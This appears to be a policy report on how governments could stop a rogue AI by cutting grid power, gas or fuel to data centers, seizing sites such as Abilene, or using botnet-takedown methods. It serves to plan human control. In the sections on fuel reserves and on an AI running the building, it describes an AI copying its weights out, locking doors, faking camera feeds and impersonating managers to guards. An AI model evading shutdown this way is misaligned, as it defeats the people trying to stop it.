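FERC has told PJM to create three new transmission services for data centers that share a site with a power plant. One is a temporary service that PJM can curtail while the customer waits for network upgrades, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. Another supplies power only when the transmission network has room and there is no emergency. A site on that service must have a protection scheme that limits how much it takes from the grid, according to JD Supra's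 *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. Data centers choose these services to get power sooner, so this authority to curtail applies only to sites that have agreed to it.

PJM then tried to extend curtailment to large users that had not brought matching new power plants. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026. It found that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM's next proposal, in November, was mainly about connecting sites. PJM would study requests from large users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM can still order utilities to shed load in an emergency, but it has no general power to cut off data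 centers ahead of other customers.

The November filings responded to FERC's June orders for six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) described urgent problems in serving the influx of large loads while keeping electricity reliable and affordable. White & Case notes that FERC left a wider rulemaking open for regions without such an operator. FERC has never asserted jurisdiction over connections for retail customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. A federal official who wanted a Virginia data center off the grid would therefore get little help from FERC and have to turn to the state, the utility or the president.

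### Emergency orders and the Irish approach

The US Department of Energy has a broader emergency power under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The Secretary of Energy can order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity during a war, or in an emergency caused by a shortage of electricity, a sudden rise in demand or "other causes". Since May 2025 the department has used this power repeatedly to keep old power plants open. During a winter storm in January 2026 it also authorised grid operators, including ERCOT, to call on backup generators at data centers. The data centers could keep computing while grid power went to other customers.

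Section 202(c) is about supplying electricity and does not mention disconnecting a customer. Government lawyers could argue that the authority to direct where electricity goes implies the authority to withhold it from a customer. The words "other causes" would support that argument, but it would stretch the section's meaning if there was no shortage.

Section 215A of the same Act is a better fit for an AI attack on the grid. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary can order measures to protect critical electrical equipment without prior notice or a hearing. Such an emergency can be a malicious act, committed through electronic communication, that threatens the systems the grid relies on. An AI's attack on power companies from a data center could plausibly qualify, and the Secretary might then order a utility to disconnect that data center. Orders last 15 days unless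 the Secretary renews them. The section would not cover an AI that was stealing money or copying itself to other servers but left the grid alone.

In Ireland, data centers used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, and a new policy could make future ones harder to switch off. Under a decision the country's energy regulator published in December 2025, large new data centers must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the power they request. They must also meet at least 80% of their annual demand from new renewable generation in Ireland. The policy protects the Irish grid in a cold, windless week, but a data center with a power plant on its own land could also keep running after the grid operator disconnected it, if the site is wired to run without the grid. A plant elsewhere that sends its power through the public network would not keep the data center running.

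### Can a grid operator act because of what a computer is doing?

None of the ordinary curtailment rules mentions what a customer's computers are doing. The Texas powers depend on a shortage or a threat to the network, and PJM's depend on limits in transmission or supply. Utilities can also disconnect customers who don't pay, tamper with meters or have dangerous wiring, but otherwise they generally have to serve similar customers on equal terms. FERC thought PJM's plan might be discriminatory even though its purpose was to prevent outages, so a grid operator that singled out one data center because of its software would have a much weaker case.

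Grid operators would also be poor judges of when to act. They can see how much power a site uses and how quickly its demand changes, but they cannot tell from this whether the chips are answering customers' questions or running a stolen model.

Data center companies argued in 2026 that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had no authority to regulate retail customers. Webb (2026) reports in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* that R. Floyd Walker, of the Public Utility Commission's staff, answered that rules for home wiring affect homeowners without regulating them. That is a good defense of technical standards for a data center's electrical equipment, but by the same reasoning, the standards give ERCOT no authority over the computing done there.

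If an AI took over a data center's power equipment and caused violent swings in demand, the grid operator could act on electrical grounds to protect the grid, without having to prove anything about the AI's aims. Training a large model can make a site's demand rise and fall by many megawatts within seconds, because thousands of chips start and pause together. Under the Texas rules, ERCOT's utilities could have to disconnect a site that trips offline during disturbances.

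For any other AI emergency, the utility would need a government order based on a different legal power, such as British emergency regulations. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not provide that power, because it applies to AI companies. A lawful order would give the utility some protection against claims from its customer, because FERC's standard transmission terms excuse a failure to deliver caused by an order from civilian or military authorities. In a real crisis, the utility would probably cut the power if the president's staff asked, and deal with any legal dispute later. But a cautious utility might want a written order first, which would delay the shutdown by hours if officials had not already prepared one.

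### After the breakers open

Data centers are designed to handle a loss of grid power as a routine fault. According to Webb, their equipment detects the loss and disconnects from the grid within milliseconds. Batteries then carry the load, typically for several minutes. Diesel generators usually start within a minute and take over before the batteries run down, so if everything works, the site's users don't notice an interruption.

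How long the site can continue depends on its fuel. A two-megawatt diesel generator, a common size at data centers, burns about 520 liters an hour at full load, or 0.26 liters per kilowatt-hour, according to data sheets. That rate is consistent with diesel's energy content of about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat per liter, of which a good generator turns a little under 40% into electricity.

A site that draws 1 gigawatt and has generators for all of it would need at least 500 two-megawatt machines, which would burn 6.24 million liters of fuel a day. A large American road tanker carries about 34,000 liters, so the site would need around 184 deliveries a day, or one every eight minutes. The Uptime Institute, which certifies the reliability of data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for a day or two. A two-day store for this site would hold about 12.5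 million liters.

The operator could make the fuel last much longer by turning off most of the chips:

| Load kept running | Diesel per day | Tankers per day | How long 12.5 million liters lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 6.24 million liters | 184 | 2 days |
| 500 MW | 3.12 million liters | 92 | 4 days |
| 100 MW | 0.62 million liters | 18 | 20 days |

A hundred megawatts is enough to run and cool about 70,000 H100 chips. If a data center's managers were helping a rogue AI, or had lost control of their systems to it, the site's generators could therefore keep a dangerous amount of computing going for weeks after the utility disconnected the site. Police could prevent resupply by turning back fuel tankers on the public road, but they would have to enter the site to stop the generators sooner.

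Some AI sites lack full backup power, so cutting their grid supply should stop most of their AI work almost at once. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had left out onsite generation and battery backup for the AI chips at its new site near Atlanta because the local grid was reliable enough. This makes commercial sense for training, since the software regularly saves its progress and can resume after an outage. Cutting the power would not erase the model weights, which would remain in storage. There is no public count of AI sites without full backup, but ERCOT should eventually learn from the Texas disclosures which of that state's large new sites have it.

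### Sites with their own power plants

Many data center developers now plan to generate their main power on site, largely because a grid connection can take years. In early 2026, Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted 46 planned US data centers with their own power plants. Their combined capacity would be 56 gigawatts, about 30% of all the data center capacity then planned in the country. Developers will not build all of it, and some of these sites will also have a grid connection. Even so, the grid will probably become less useful to governments as a way to stop AI systems.

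The best-known examples are the data centers built in and around Memphis, Tennessee, by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. At its first site, Colossus, xAI installed gas turbines on trailers while it waited for more grid power. It had run turbines for about a year when the county health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025, with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. The second site, Colossus 2, was the largest AI data center in operation in September 2026, when Epoch AI estimated that its computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts. Much of its power comes from turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state's permit board approved 41 turbines in March 2026. Those turbines have a capacity of about 1,200 megawatts, roughly what a site of that size needs once cooling is included.

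The local utility cannot stop Colossus 2 by cutting off grid power if the turbines can carry the load. Mississippi regulates the turbines, while Tennessee has authority over the main computing halls. Federal officials could act in both states, but they would need legal authority over the power plant or the building.

Officials may find it easier to stop a site that runs on gas turbines and has no diesel reserve than a grid-connected site with two days of diesel, provided they can give orders to the pipeline company. Turbines of this kind turn about 35% of the energy in gas into electricity, so a 1-gigawatt site burns roughly 6.5 million cubic meters a day. No data center keeps that much gas in tanks. If the pipeline company closed the valve that serves the site, the turbines would soon stop, unless they could switch to another fuel.

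The law on gas has the same limitation as the law on electricity. Under the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978, the president can declare an emergency and direct gas supplies when a severe shortage threatens homes and other high-priority users. Pipeline regulators can order an unsafe pipeline to close. Neither power was written for cutting off gas to a dangerous computer when the pipeline itself is safe.

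Permits are slower still, because a regulator that wants to revoke an air permit normally has to give notice and hear the company's case, which can take months. Section 303 of the Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency act at once against a source of pollution that presents an imminent and substantial danger to public health. But the danger has to come from the pollution, and the agency's own order lasts no more than 60 days unless the agency goes to court. Events in the Memphis area also give some reason to doubt that officials would use permits aggressively. In Southaven, xAI ran turbines for months without air permits, and Mississippi regulators accepted this because they classed the turbines as temporary. Environmental lawyers and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, argued that federal law required permits from the start.

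Permits are more useful before construction, when the company still needs the state's approval. The conditions in the Texas wind farm order bind both current and future owners. A state could similarly make an air permit for onsite turbines conditional on a tested way to shut them down. But a legislature would probably have to authorise this first, since air regulators' powers concern pollution.

### The danger of sudden disconnection

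Power plants must always produce as much electricity as customers are using. If a large user suddenly disconnects, the generators face less resistance and speed up, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 cycles per second in North America. Voltage also rises nearby. If frequency or voltage rises too far, other data centers and then power plants disconnect to protect their equipment, which can cause a blackout.

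On 10 July 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. The line's equipment tried several times to restore it, so the area had six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Losing the line was minor, but many data centers had backup systems that counted the dips and switched to batteries and generators after the third one in a minute. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, found that the data centers' own controls had caused the drop in demand. Frequency and voltage rose but stayed within safe limits. Many data centers had to reconnect by hand, so demand took hours to return.

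The same thing happened on a larger scale on 22 July 2026. Henry reports in *Large Load Risk* that after a fault on another 230-kilovolt line, roughly 3,000 megawatts of data center load in Northern Virginia switched to backup power and the grid's frequency spiked. Virginia is part of the Eastern grid, which is large enough to absorb such a shock. The Texas grid is far smaller. Ricardo de Azevedo of ON.energy, which sells backup power to data centers, told Webb that losing 2,600 megawatts at once in West Texas could "take down the whole region". De Azevedo has a commercial interest in the problem, but ERCOT has also warned that such losses could make frequency and voltage unstable.

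Regulators have responded by trying to keep data centers on the grid. Rules that Texas approved in July 2026 require large computing sites to ride through brief disturbances, staying connected until normal power returns. They apply to sites that received ERCOT's approval to draw power on or after 15 November 2025. An industry group for cryptocurrency miners puts the cost at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would set similar requirements for computing sites of 50 megawatts or more, including existing sites that expand past that size after 1 November 2026. Projects already under way would be treated separately.

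National rules are less advanced. In July, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file reliability standards for computing loads by 31 December, making a voluntary timetable compulsory (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks*, 2026). The first standards will cover computer models, studies and connection requirements, but will not set a minimum ride-through performance for the whole industry, according to a July presentation by PJM (2026). NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

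FERC also told NERC to write rules for registering the companies responsible for these loads. In an AI emergency, registration could help officials know whom to call about a large site, but it would not show what was running there.

The Virginia events suggest that disconnecting many data centers at once is a risky way to stop an AI. Thousands of megawatts of demand left the grid, but the data centers had batteries and generators to keep their computers running. If a government ordered utilities to cut power to data centers across a region, it could black out the surrounding towns while the AI kept running on diesel generators.

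It would be safer for operators to stop the computing first, over perhaps half an hour, while power plants reduced their output to match. The utility could then open the breakers so that nobody could restart the machines with grid power. The 30-minute limit in Texas shows that regulators consider this pace realistic for a 260-megawatt site. If an operator refused or could not comply, the utility could disconnect that site alone. The Eastern grid has already survived suddenly losing three times the load of a 1-gigawatt site. In Texas, the grid operator would need to know how many other large sites were about to disconnect.

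## What would it take to seize or disable a hyperscale data center?

With the operator's help, a government could probably stop most of the computing at a hyperscale data center within an hour, then need several more hours to confirm that nothing was still running. If the operator refused, officials would have to find and open the right switches themselves, which might take most of a day. Running the site afterwards would be much harder than stopping it. These are rough estimates based on accidents and engineering figures, because no government is known to have shut down a site this large against its operator's wishes.

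### What the government is trying to achieve

A government that only wants to stop the computing can halt the jobs or cut the power. Investigators will also want to preserve evidence, including the model weights and records of what the AI did. A government that fears someone will restart the machines may want to remove them, and one that wants the computing power for itself will try to run the site under state control.

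Stopping an AI can conflict with preserving evidence. Cutting the power stops a model quickly, but it also erases the chips' working memory, so investigators would lose the details of whatever the AI was doing. The weights would survive, but operators usually encrypt the storage drives and may keep the keys somewhere else, so police who took the drives might be unable to read them. Losing some evidence for the sake of speed is probably justified if an AI seems to be copying itself to servers elsewhere, but probably not in a fraud investigation.

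### The size of a real site

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is the third-largest known AI data center by the power its computing equipment can draw, according to Epoch AI. Crusoe, a data center company, built it on a site that another company, Lancium, developed. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two buildings were operating by 1 November 2026.

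| Feature | Abilene campus |
|---|---|
| Land | 1,100 acres |
| Buildings | 8 |
| Floor area | about 4 million square feet |
| Power for computing equipment | 824 MW (103 MW per building) |
| AI chips | about 400,000 |
| Racks of AI chips | about 5,600 |
| Capital cost | $31.2 billion |
| Permanent staff | at least 57; Oracle expects nearly 1,700, including a nearby expansion |
| Guards | no public figure |

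The land and floor area come from a fact sheet by Oracle (2025), and the power and cost are Epoch AI's estimates. Crusoe (2025) designed each building to hold up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a single network. Nvidia puts 72 of these chips in a rack, so a full building has about 700 racks. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists Building 3 as having 484,960 square feet on one floor, which is more than eight American football fields.

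The staffing figures vary widely. Lancium promised at least 57 employees in return for a tax break, according to Quartz (2026), which expects the real number to be in the low hundreds. Pitcock (2026) claims in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, a post on Oracle's blog, that such sites typically employ more than a thousand people. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, so if everyone worked shifts, a staff of 57 would put about 11 people on site at any moment, and a staff of 1,700 would put about 340 there. The companies have not said how many guards they employ, though Oracle advertised for a physical security manager at Abilene in early 2025, according to the trade publication DCD.

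Police who arrive at night may find very few staff to help them. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reported that only three were on duty when a voltage dip stopped the cooling for two data halls in August 2023. Microsoft admitted that this was too few to restart the chillers in time, and temporarily increased the team to seven.

### The order and the entry

Officials would need different legal orders to search a data center and to shut it down. A US search warrant lets officers enter and take evidence of a crime, but it does not normally require a company to stop operating, so a shutdown would need an order under one of the emergency powers. Getting a warrant can be quick, since a federal judge can approve one by telephone, and officers can enter without one if waiting would put lives in danger.

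Working out who should receive the order may be harder. At Abilene, the people who can open a circuit breaker may work for Crusoe, while those who can suspend a cloud account work for Oracle and those who manage the AI jobs work for OpenAI, probably in another state. An order that named only OpenAI would not oblige Crusoe's electricians to do anything. Officials would therefore want to serve all the companies at once, and in person if they suspected that the AI could read company email.

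### Stopping the machines

If the operator cooperates, its engineers can use the control plane to drain the site, refusing new jobs and letting current ones save their progress before they end. They can also halt everything immediately. Individual machines stop quickly. Amazon gives customers two minutes' warning before it takes back its cheapest interruptible machines, and Google gives 30 seconds. There is no published shutdown time for a whole campus. At Abilene, the electricity grid might limit how fast the site shuts down, since a gradual stop over half an hour would be easier on the Texas grid than the sudden loss of more than 800 megawatts.

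If officials fear that the AI will copy itself elsewhere, they should cut the outside network links first. One terabyte of model weights could be copied out over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds, far less time than it takes to drain a site. The internal network has to stay up so that technicians can still send commands to the machines. An operator that runs its control plane from another city would lock itself out by cutting the outside links, so it needs to know in advance which commands its staff can give from inside the building.

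Once the jobs have stopped, electricians can open the breakers for each hall and isolate the batteries and backup generators. The cooling should go off last, because turning it off to force a shutdown could ruin the drives that hold the evidence. In the Microsoft accident, the chillers failed at 08:43 UTC and the company decided at 11:34 to shut down the equipment in both halls, according to Brent Ozar's timeline (2023). By then, heat had damaged some of the storage hardware.

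### Checking that nothing still runs

Metered electricity use gives a quick indication of whether a shutdown worked, but a small remaining load can still power many chips. Each rack at Abilene uses roughly 150 kilowatts. If a building's load fell from 103 megawatts to 1 megawatt, the remaining power could run nearly seven racks, or almost 500 chips, which is more than enough for several copies of a large model.

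Inspectors would therefore have to look at every rack. At one minute each, 5,600 racks would take 93 hours, or a little under five hours for a team of 20. They would also have to check the storage and network equipment and the computers that run the building. Even a perfect inspection would not reveal copies at other sites.

Somebody then has to keep the machines off. American workplace safety rules require electricians to lock a switch in the off position before they work on equipment, and police could put their own padlocks on the same switches. Posting one guard at each of the eight buildings around the clock would take about 40 officers. That number doesn't include guards for the site's boundary, which would be more than five miles long if the land were square.

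### If the operator refuses

Without the operator's engineers, the police would have to rely on the power switches. A 2021 fire at a Strasbourg data center owned by OVH, a French cloud company, suggests that cutting the power can be slow even when everyone wants it off. The alarm sounded at 00:35. According to DCD's account of the official investigation, OVH staff cut the emergency power to the burning building at 01:13 and to the others at 01:28. The utility disconnected the site at its substation at 01:30, but the burning building still had power at 02:14.

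The local fire service gave a later time for the disconnection. According to a summary of its report on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers, the utility's crew arrived at 01:20 but did not disconnect the supply until 03:28, with current still in the inverters that feed the site from its batteries. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* reports that the site had no general cut-off switch and that firefighters met electric arcs more than a metre long. On either account, isolating the site took between one and three hours from the alarm.

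Police at Abilene would have far more to isolate, though they would probably not be working in a fire. Epoch AI lists eight buildings, a 200-megawatt substation, a 1-gigawatt substation and an onsite gas power plant. Sending two electricians and two officers to each of the 11 places would take 44 people. This is only a rough minimum, since neither governments nor operators have published an estimate. The electricians could come from the local utility, but they would work without the people who know the site's wiring.

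When several companies share a site, they are unlikely to all refuse a government order. OpenAI's managers might go to court while Crusoe's technicians opened the breakers with police officers beside them. The hardest case is a site where one company owns the building, the chips and the power plant, and its staff are loyal to the owner or take instructions from the AI.

### When an AI runs the building

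In 2018 Google let an AI system directly control the cooling at several of its data centers, and staff could take back control at any time. AI could also come to manage doors, cameras and repair schedules. If a rogue AI gained control of these systems, it might lock doors, send false temperature readings, or show the police an empty hall on a camera feed. It could also call the guards in their manager's voice and tell them the warrant was forged.

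Ordinary automation can obstruct a shutdown even without hostile intent. At OVH's Strasbourg data center, the diesel generators were set to start automatically whenever grid power failed, so staff had to disable them to avoid feeding electricity into the burning site. Police would have to do the same before cutting grid power.

Manual overrides help because they don't depend on the software. Large circuit breakers normally have a mechanical trip button that works whatever the control room's screens show. Building codes generally require doors to open from the inside without a key or password, and police can force a door from the outside. Some computer rooms have an emergency button that cuts power to the whole room, but US electrical rules do not require one in every data center, and many operators avoid them because someone may press one by accident.

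Overrides are useful only to people who know where they are. They work better for turning equipment off than on, because automatic protection interferes with restarts but rarely with shutdowns. In the Microsoft accident, for example, such protection kept staff from restarting the failed chillers by hand because the water in the cooling loop was already too warm. False messages are a more serious problem, because an AI might not need to control the doors if it could persuade the guards to keep them shut. Officials and operators can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on how to verify an order, such as by calling a known number from a telephone outside the company's network.

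### Removing the chips or running them

A loaded rack of this type weighs about 1.36 tonnes, so removing all of Abilene's racks would mean moving roughly 7,600 tonnes, or about 380 truckloads of 20 tonnes each. Workers would first have to disconnect every rack from its liquid cooling. No estimate exists of how long removal would take, but Epoch AI thinks Building 1 took about three months to go from the first rack deliveries to full operation. Removal should be faster because it requires no testing, but clearing eight buildings would still probably take weeks. If the aim is to stop someone from reassembling the model, investigators could remove the storage drives much sooner and leave the racks behind locked doors.

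Running the site is harder because it takes more than physical possession. The operator's engineers log in with credentials that are not kept in the building, and the encryption keys may be on servers in another state or country. The company can revoke both the credentials and the keys from its headquarters once it learns of the raid. A government could wipe the machines and install its own software, which might take skilled engineers weeks or months. It would then have many working chips, but not the model unless it could decrypt the weights.

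The Microsoft accident suggests how much work a restart takes, even for an owner with every password. According to DCD, the chillers were running again at 12:12 UTC, 38 minutes after the decision to shut down, and all the equipment had power by 15:10. The last customer accounts did not return until 08:45 the next morning. According to iTnews, technicians removed storage components and refitted them one at a time to find the faulty ones, and temporarily put some broken parts back to recover data. An automated tool slowed them down by marking healthy machines as unhealthy. The accident involved only two halls, so restarting Abilene, which has eight buildings, would probably take more work.

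A large cluster also needs constant repair. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, mostly from hardware faults. At the same rate, 400,000 chips would have an interruption every seven or eight minutes. A government without spare parts or the manufacturer's support would lose the site gradually, as more of it stopped working every week. It would also struggle to replace the staff. Quartz reports that 51% of operators in a 2024 Uptime Institute survey had difficulty finding qualified candidates.

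The realistic way to run a seized site is to keep the existing employees and change who gives them orders. This requires cooperation from the company, or at least from its engineers, and a government that has that much cooperation has less need to seize the site. A government that only wants to turn the machines off needs much less cooperation.

### Preparing a shutdown in advance

The main technical proposal is *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The paper lists measures that governments might need for a coordinated halt and grades each one by technical readiness. Regular inspections of data centers and controls installed at the data center, such as kill switches for the chips,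 get a high grade, meaning that no technological hurdle remains. Controls built into the chips and controls that rely on software get a low grade, meaning that no working prototype exists.

In their appendix on emergencies, they call shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" if the AI is confined to data centers. If it has spread to personal computers, they doubt that stopping it is feasible at all, and can suggest only drastic measures for further research, such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid. They add that finding the hardware a rogue AI is using could be effectively impossible. Their proposals for concentrating AI chips in a small number of registered data centers would therefore help with an emergency shutdown as much as any off switch would.

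The high grade for data center controls deserves some caution. It covers several measures, including kill switches, limits on the connections between chips, and ways of telling from outside what the chips are doing, which look much harder to achieve than kill switches. The paper calls its grades preliminary and does not estimate what any measure would cost or how fast it would work. A kill switch would also give hackers and foreign spies a new target, since anyone who gained control of it could shut down a $31 billion site. The safest design might be a manual isolating switch with no network connection.

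The chip licences that the Center for a New American Security proposed would let authorities disable a data center without entering it. But countries with access to advanced AI chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every chip, as Axios notes, and the millions of chips already installed would not have it. Axios also describes shutdown software that companies are building themselves. OpenAI wants fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems, and a Salesforce product can halt one AI agent or a customer's entire account and block the credentials the agent needs.

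Adapting fire-safety measures would be a cheaper way to prepare. After the Strasbourg fire, OVH told French investigators that it was introducing emergency procedures for cutting a data center's power quickly. It also had all its sites inspected within four months and invited local fire services to get to know the French sites. For an AI emergency, a government could similarly ask operators for a current site plan, labelled breakers, the names of the people on duty, and an occasional drill like the ones in the British amendments.

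### What the strikes in the Gulf did

The best evidence on the physical destruction of cloud data centers comes from Iran's wartime drone strikes of 1 March 2026, which hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third, in Bahrain, with a nearby explosion. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

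AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers that are supposed to back each other up. The drone strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reports that the third kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because several sites went down together. Cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

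In September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. The damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what AWS's services were designed to survive, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Most customers were back in operation by then. They had moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to an AWS statement quoted in Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

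An AI with copies in other regions could recover in the same way, so destroying a building achieves little more against it than switching the building off, and does far more lasting damage. Six months after the strikes, AWS was still replacing equipment and could not say when service would return, and investigators could not have recovered evidence from the lost drives. A government that shuts down a site with its breakers can restart it if the alarm was false.

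*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival powers can deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. This theory concerns attacks by foreign states, which have no lawful way into a data center and may start a war by striking it. The host state has no reason to bomb the building because its police can enter it, and it can also act through the courts and the local utility.

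## What do police takedowns of criminal hosting and botnets show?

Police can close a criminal data center for good, but criminal networks spread over many rented or hijacked machines often recover from a takedown within weeks or months. A takedown is a coordinated police or court action that disables servers, domains or networks. Takedowns are the closest precedent for stopping an AI that has escaped its developer, because in both cases the authorities have to find and disable software on machines they do not control. How well the precedent fits depends mainly on whether the AI needs scarce chips or can run on ordinary computers.

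### How criminals keep their servers online

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software (malware) and control without the owners' knowledge. The infected machines regularly contact a command server, which the criminals use to make them send spam, steal passwords or install more malware. The machines find this server through an internet address or domain name written into the malware. If the police disable the server, the machines stay infected but receive no new commands.

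Criminals often rent command servers from bulletproof hosts, companies that knowingly shield their customers from complaints and police. Early bulletproof hosts ran their own networks. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) explain in *Platforms in Everything* that defenders learned to recognise these networks by their unusually high concentration of abuse. Many hosts then switched to renting servers from legitimate companies and reselling them, which hid the criminal machines among lawful ones.

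### Seizing the machines

In September 2019, after a five-year investigation, German police raided CyberBunker, a bulletproof host in a former NATO bunker at Traben-Trarbach. According to the German broadcaster DW, the 5,000-square-metre building had iron doors and went five floors underground. Its customers included Wall Street Market, a marketplace for illegal goods, which buyers could reach only through anonymising software.

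More than 600 officers took part and seized roughly 200 servers, according to Data Center Dynamics. That many servers would fit in about five full racks, roughly a thousandth of the number of racks at Abilene. Police arrested seven people, some of them at a local restaurant and none at the data center. Because they were away from the data center, they presumably couldn't wipe the machines as the officers came in.

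The bunker did not reopen as a data center, and in December 2021 a court convicted eight people. But police could identify few of the customers from the seized servers. Dissent (2021), in *Darknet operators of “cyber bunker” convicted and sentenced in Germany*, reports that prosecutors opened 227 cases against customers and had to drop most of them because they could not identify the customers. The raid also did not clean up infected computers elsewhere. Lalji and Ullrich (2020), in *Cyberbunker 2.0*, examined traffic still arriving at the host's old internet addresses months later and found substantial botnet activity.

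For at least two of the accused, this was the second bunker that police had raided, according to Krebs on Security (2019), so losing the first had not stopped them from finding another. According to a German Federal Court ruling published by the law journal HRRS, the business began in about 2000, when one defendant started hosting websites in another former NATO bunker, in the Netherlands. The same ruling shows that ownership of seized machines can remain unsettled for a long time, since prosecutors had to appeal after the trial court refused to confiscate some of the equipment.

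Dutch police had easier targets in 2025 because the hosts they pursued kept their servers in ordinary commercial data centers. In February they seized 127 servers in Amsterdam from the host Zservers. In November they seized about 250 physical machines in The Hague and Zoetermeer from another host, which had come up in more than 80 investigations since 2022. Botcrawl, a security website, counted thousands of servers in the November seizure, but most of these were virtual servers, software partitions that let many customers share one physical machine.

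### Cutting the network link

In November 2008, the network companies Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric cut worldwide spam by more than half when they disconnected McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, without touching its servers. Whoever controlled McColo was based in Moscow, according to *Another one bytes the dust* (Spamhaus, 2008). Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, had warned about McColo for years. *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo* (Claburn, 2008) recounts that the journalist Brian Krebs spent four months collecting evidence about McColo from security companies. The two network companies withdrew their service after he showed them the evidence.

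When McColo was shut down, six major botnets lost contact with their command servers. Spamhaus measured a drop of about 60% in attempts to deliver spam. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, partly because some companies counted only the spam that got past their first filters. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) checked the effect using seven weeks of email records from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Ordinary email stayed fairly steady while spam fell sharply. The provider had rejected 900,000 messages to nonexistent addresses on some days before the disconnection, and rejected about 50,000 a day afterwards.

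On 15 November McColo got back online through a reseller of network capacity. The reseller's supplier, Telia, cut the connection within hours, but by then the infected machines had started sending spam again. Some of the botnets' command servers were already moving to Russia. Spam began to rise after two weeks, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), and Google (2009) found that it had returned to its old level by the second half of March.

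Those few hours online would matter much more with an AI, which could copy its weights elsewhere within minutes. A government that isolates a data center would therefore need to block every route out of it, including any that a reseller could open later. Disconnection can also damage an investigation. Spamhaus assumed that McColo's disconnection had set back any police inquiries into its customers.

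### Taking over the command servers

Police can also take control of a botnet's command servers and leave them running. The operators of the Emotet botnet sold access to infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) reports that police took down Emotet in January 2021 after a two-year investigation in eight countries. Paganini's *Operation Reacharound* (2021) reports that they took over at least 700 servers.

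Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) reports that the authorities gained control of Emotet from the inside and redirected infected computers to servers run by the police. On 25 April the police used this control to uninstall Emotet from those computers.

Even so, Emotet came back in November, almost ten months after the takedown. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version of Emotet on computers it had already infected. Researchers who tracked the new network thought it was still small. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites a finding that the operators of Conti, a ransomware group, had greatly influenced the return. The police had removed nearly every working copy of Emotet, but its authors still had the code, and they had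 partners with a botnet of their own.

Since 2024 European and North American police have repeated such actions under the name Operation Endgame:

| Phase | Countries | Servers | Domains | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 7 | More than 100 | More than 2,000 | 4 arrests |
| May 2025 | 7 | About 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | 10 | 1,025 | 20 | 1 arrest |
| June 2026 | 8 | 326 | 142 | €41 million in cryptocurrency frozen |
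| November 2026 | 9 | 235 | 257 | 681 infected websites cleaned |

The 2024 figures come from Fortune (2024), and the May 2025 figures come from Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*. Heise's *Operation Endgame 3* (2025) gives the server count for November 2025. Breached.company (2026) reports the totals for June 2026, the larger of that year's two phases, which hit the password-stealing malware StealC and another strain, Amadey.

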